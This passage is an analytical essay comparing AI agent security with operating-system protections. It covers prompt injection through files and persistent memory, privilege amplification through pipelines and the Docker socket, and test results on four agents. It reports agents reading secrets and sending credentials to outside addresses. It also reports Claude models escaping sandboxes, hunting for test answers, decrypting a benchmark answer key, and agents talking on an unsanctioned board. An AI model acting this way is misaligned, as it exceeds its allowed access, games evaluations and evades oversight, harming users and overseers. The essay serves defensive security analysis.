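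Setuid programs could avoid this by taking on the user's ID before opening a file for that user. An agent can do the equivalent with an "on-behalf-of" token, which carries only the rights of the person asking. The company then has to issue and manage these tokens, and a token that is too narrow will interrupt legitimate work.

### Variables, search paths and memory

Commands that an agent runs inherit environment variables, as any Unix program does. *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* reports a test scenario in which a simple agent based on GPT-5.1 had secrets in its environment. The agent accessed them in all ten runs, although the task didn't call for it, and it needed no software flaw to do so. The scenario was built to expose this weakness, so the result doesn't show how often it happens in ordinary work.

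NVIDIA considers it reasonable to keep secrets in variables in a container that runs only its owner's code, but not in one where an agent can run unreviewed code. Even with the network blocked, the agent can still repeat a secret in its reply. Lampson would have called the reply a legitimate channel, since the user is supposed to receive it. If several people share the agent, that user may receive someone else's secret.

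Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems*, point out that an add-on able to change the search path or replace a helper script can substitute another program for a tool the agent trusts. They recommend recording where each tool came from and locking the list of tools so that nothing the agent runs can alter it.

NVIDIA recommends starting the sandbox with few or no credentials and adding only those the task requires. People suggested much the same for telnetd's environment variables in 1995. A separate service that the agent can't reach can issue a token that expires quickly.

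Agents also inherit text from their own earlier sessions, which Unix programs didn't. Many keep a memory of past work and a file of standing instructions. Anthropic warns that if a prompt injection gets into either one, the agent reloads it every time it starts. A malicious line in a shell start-up file persists in the same way, but it has to be a valid command, while an injected instruction can look like an ordinary note.

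NVIDIA advises deleting and rebuilding sandboxes regularly, for example weekly for virtual machines, which clears out old credentials and leftover code. This doesn't solve the memory problem, because developers keep an agent's memory on purpose and will copy it into the new sandbox. Anthropic expects that checking this memory with a classifier at the start of each session will have to become more common.

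### Helper services with more power than the agent

On Linux, Docker normally relies on a background service that runs as root. Programs send it requests through a socket, a connection point that appears as a file. A developer whose project uses containers may want to give the sandboxed agent access to that socket. Anthropic warns that this can expose powerful system services to the agent and let it bypass the sandbox.

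Docker's service does privileged work for its callers, as setuid programs used to. Poettering's case for services over setuid programs holds for a service with a narrow job, such as changing a password. But Docker's service accepts such broad requests that a caller can gain root privileges without exploiting a bug. The no_new_privs flag doesn't prevent this, but Docker Sandboxes does by running a private copy of the service.

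Build pipelines, the automatic jobs that test, package and publish a project, can have a similar effect because they often hold credentials for live systems. Even a well-confined agent can use those credentials indirectly if it can edit a script and start the pipeline, which *Security Risks in Tool-Enabled AI Agents* calls "privilege amplification". In the paper's experiment, pipeline scripts leaked secrets in all ten runs of one scenario. The paper proposes checking scripts against a policy before they run and requiring a person's approval for high-risk operations such as deployment. Separating the jobs properly is just as important, as Cline's developers learned when the job that sorted reports shared stored files with the job that published releases.

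MCP servers can also have more power than the agent. Anthropic first ran Cowork's local MCP servers inside the virtual machine, then moved them to the host for good practical reasons. Inside the machine they were hard to audit and broke when it was updated, and some needed a database or another program on the host. Anthropic now treats them like any other software a user might install and leaves administrators to decide which to allow. An MCP server on the host now has to guard against the agent that calls it, as a setuid program had to guard against its user, but its developer may not have planned for a hostile caller.

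### Several agents under one account

Developers often run more than one agent at a time. If the agents all run under the developer's user ID without a sandbox, file permissions let each one change the others' settings, instructions and memory. A prompt injection that reaches an agent with few tools could spread this way to an agent with many.

NVIDIA recommends running an agent's tools under their own account where possible. Codex on Windows does this, but two Codex sessions would apparently share one pair of sandbox accounts. Android's practice of giving every app its own ID is a better model for keeping agents apart.

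Separate accounts also help people find out afterwards what happened. If three agents share the developer's account, a log of deleted files may show only the developer's name. The 2026 Singapore Consensus, a report with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, puts least privilege and traceable identity first and second among ten principles for managing the risks of agents (Bengio, Kankanhalli et al., 2026).

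There is less agreement on what identity an agent should have. Anthropic is still considering whether agents should have their own identities or act as extensions of their users and inherit the users' permissions. Cowork combines the two approaches. It acts for the user, but its virtual machine gets a limited token for each session, which can be revoked without affecting the user's other access.

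Agents on separate accounts or machines may still be able to communicate if they use the same services. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that roughly 1,200 OpenAI agents that were meant to be isolated had communicated on an unsanctioned message board. Saltzer and Schroeder's principle of least common mechanism addresses this risk. Anything that several agents can both read and write is a possible storage channel, whatever its intended purpose.

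### Four agents and nine protections

Pirch and colleagues compared four agents to operating systems more systematically. All four are general-purpose assistants that run on the user's computer, connect to services such as chat and e-mail, and accept add-on skills. OpenClaw is the original. IronClaw is a security-focused version written mainly in Rust, Nanobot has a core of fewer than 6,000 lines of code, and NVIDIA's NemoClaw runs OpenClaw inside a container.

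The comparison covers nine protections that operating systems commonly have:

| Protection | What it would mean for an agent | Agents with at least part of it |
|---|---|---|
| Controlled interface to the machine | Tools use a few fixed, checked operations | OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw |
| Process isolation | Each tool or user's session has separate data | None |
| Sandboxing | Tools reach only approved files and resources | All four |
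| Application privileges | Each skill has only the permissions it needs | OpenClaw, IronClaw, NemoClaw |
| Network filtering | Tools contact only approved addresses | IronClaw, NemoClaw |
| Safer programming languages | The agent's own code avoids memory errors | IronClaw |
| A small trusted computing base | Little code has full power | Nanobot |
| Protected logs | The agent can't erase its own record | NemoClaw |
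| Separation of data and code | Text from outside can't act as an instruction | IronClaw, NemoClaw |

All four agents put trusted and untrusted text into one context, the text the model reads when it decides what to do. A web page therefore sits next to the user's request and can influence the next step. Pirch and colleagues compare this to running programs without separate memory. They suggest giving each tool call a fresh context with only what that call needs. CaMeL similarly uses one model to read untrusted text and another to plan the work.

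The four also enforced their file access rules at the same privilege level as the code that processes input, so an attacker who takes over that code can ignore the rules. OpenSSH's developers split their server to prevent this.

Pirch and colleagues then ran up to 16 tests on each agent, restoring a virtual machine to the same state before every run. They counted a protection as having failed if the attacker reached the goal within three tries:

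| Tests failed | OpenClaw | IronClaw | Nanobot | NemoClaw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sandboxing | 5 of 5 | 1 of 5 | 0 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Process isolation | 5 of 5 | 3 of 3 | 3 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| All tests that applied | 16 of 16 | 7 of 12 | 7 of 15 | 11 of 16 |

Sandboxing worked well when it was on, but OpenClaw doesn't use it by default, and the researchers had to turn it on for Nanobot. Isolation was poor in every agent, and none could stop one user from obtaining another's data. Keeping users apart was the first thing time-sharing systems had to do, but the agents' developers hadn't yet addressed it.

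These results came from an open-weight Qwen model. When the researchers repeated the tests with GPT-5.5, OpenClaw failed 5 of 16 instead of all 16, while IronClaw failed 6 instead of 7. They conclude that the choice of model hardly affects many of the attacks, which seems to understate OpenClaw's improvement. On the other hand, a real attacker would adapt the prompts to the new model, and the researchers mostly didn't.

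The study did not cover coding agents, because Pirch and colleagues consider those agents' environments and privileges more tightly controlled. That assumption is fair for an agent that runs on a company's servers or in a good sandbox, but not for one that a developer starts in an ordinary terminal. The design problems the study found probably carry over to that case, though the failure counts may not.

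### What Anthropic changed in its own products

When a developer opens a new project, Claude Code asks whether to trust the folder. In its account of Claude Code and Cowork, Anthropic says that between mid-2025 and January 2026 it received reports of three flaws that let code run before the developer had agreed. In the most direct case, Claude Code read the project's settings during start-up, so a hook written by a stranger could run before the question appeared.

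Anthropic fixed all three by processing the project's settings only after the developer accepts. The older check-then-use mistakes left a gap between the check and the use, whereas here the use came before the check. All three assumed that a file on the developer's own computer needed less suspicion than a message from the internet. Anthropic now advises other developers to treat both with the same suspicion.

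Another failure involved Cowork's list of approved domains, which had to include Anthropic's own service because the agent can't work without it. A malicious file could lead Claude to upload the user's documents to an attacker's account on that service. The proxy allowed the upload because its destination was approved. Anthropic added a second proxy, inside the virtual machine, that accepts only requests carrying that machine's own session token. Anthropic's servers couldn't easily make this check, because the upload looked like any other customer's request.

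The repair moves Cowork a little closer to object capabilities. A request that once only had to name an approved address must now also carry a token issued for this session. The agent can still misuse whatever that token allows, but it can't use someone else's token with the same address.

Anthropic also tested a case in which the bad instruction comes from the user. In an internal exercise in February 2026, a researcher persuaded an employee to give Claude Code a prompt that looked routine but included sending cloud credentials to an outside address. Claude sent them in 24 of 25 repetitions. Defences that look for departures from the user's wishes could not detect the attack because the user had supplied the instruction. Anthropic concluded that only limits on files and network access would stop such an attack. With the default settings of Claude Code's sandbox, the protection would come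 mainly from the network limit.

Cowork's virtual machine provides stronger isolation, but it also prevents the security software that many companies install on employees' computers from monitoring what programs do inside it. Administrators can retrieve event logs afterwards, but Anthropic accepts that this isn't the same as live monitoring.

Anthropic's general lesson is to be wary of custom components, because the hypervisors, gVisor and seccomp held up while the software it wrote around them failed. That fits the history, but it is weaker evidence for the older components than it seems. Nobody needed to break a hypervisor in these incidents, because there was an easier way out. Established software can also hide flaws for years, as Linux did with Copy Fail for almost nine. Still, a boundary that a company writes itself has no track record, so an established one is usually the better choice.

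### Where the comparison breaks down

Pirch and colleagues treat the language model as an untrusted user and the software around it as the kernel. This analogy works well for questions about rights, because an agent's commands are ordinary processes, but less well for predicting what the agent will do.

Multics's hardware could refuse to execute data as code, and modern processors can too, but a language model reads both instructions and data as text. Pirch and colleagues acknowledge that there is no widely adopted way to separate them. Training reduces the problem. Anthropic reports that on a benchmark from the security company Gray Swan, prompt injections succeeded against Claude Opus 4.7 in about 0.1% of single attempts. The figure rose to 5–6% after 100 attempts that adapted to the model's responses, whereas repeated requests don't weaken a file permission.

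This also makes it hard to decide how far to trust an agent. A Unix account usually belongs to one person, whose intentions an administrator can judge to some extent. An agent may work for the developer until it opens a file containing somebody else's instructions, then follow those instead under the same user ID.

Agents may also search for gaps. When the kernel denies an ordinary program access to a file, the program usually reports an error or carries on without the file. An agent may try to get around the refusal. Anthropic has seen Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, look through a project's history for the answers to a coding test, and identify a benchmark to decrypt its answer key, all without being asked to. Anthropic thinks that more capable models make fewer mistakes but are better at finding workarounds that nobody thought to forbid.

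OpenAI's first network limits on Windows relied on programs obeying their environment variables, which most well-behaved programs do. An agent that keeps trying to download a package might work out why the connection failed and try another way, even without hostile intent. Such limits still catch simple accidents, but developers can't count on them to stop a persistent agent.

The hardest difference to handle may be that agents need wide access to be useful. Least privilege depends on someone knowing in advance what a task requires. A phone app's developer usually knows, but a developer who asks an agent to find the cause of a bug doesn't yet know which files or tools it will need. OpenAI rejected Windows's AppContainer for this reason. The narrow permissions for each tool that Pirch and colleagues recommend would help, but if the agent has to ask for every addition, the developer is back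 to approving prompts.

Companies are under pressure to give agents more access. Anthropic writes that a year earlier it would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down one of its internal services. It now grants such access routinely because this makes its developers more productive.

Agents are in some ways easier to confine than people. A time-sharing user kept an account and its files for years, but a developer can delete an agent's machine after one task. Starting a virtual machine for every command would have been unbearably slow on an interactive system, but NVIDIA points out that the overhead is often modest compared with that of calling the model. An agent can also do a day's work on a machine that has never held the developer's e-mail, photographs or SSH keys.
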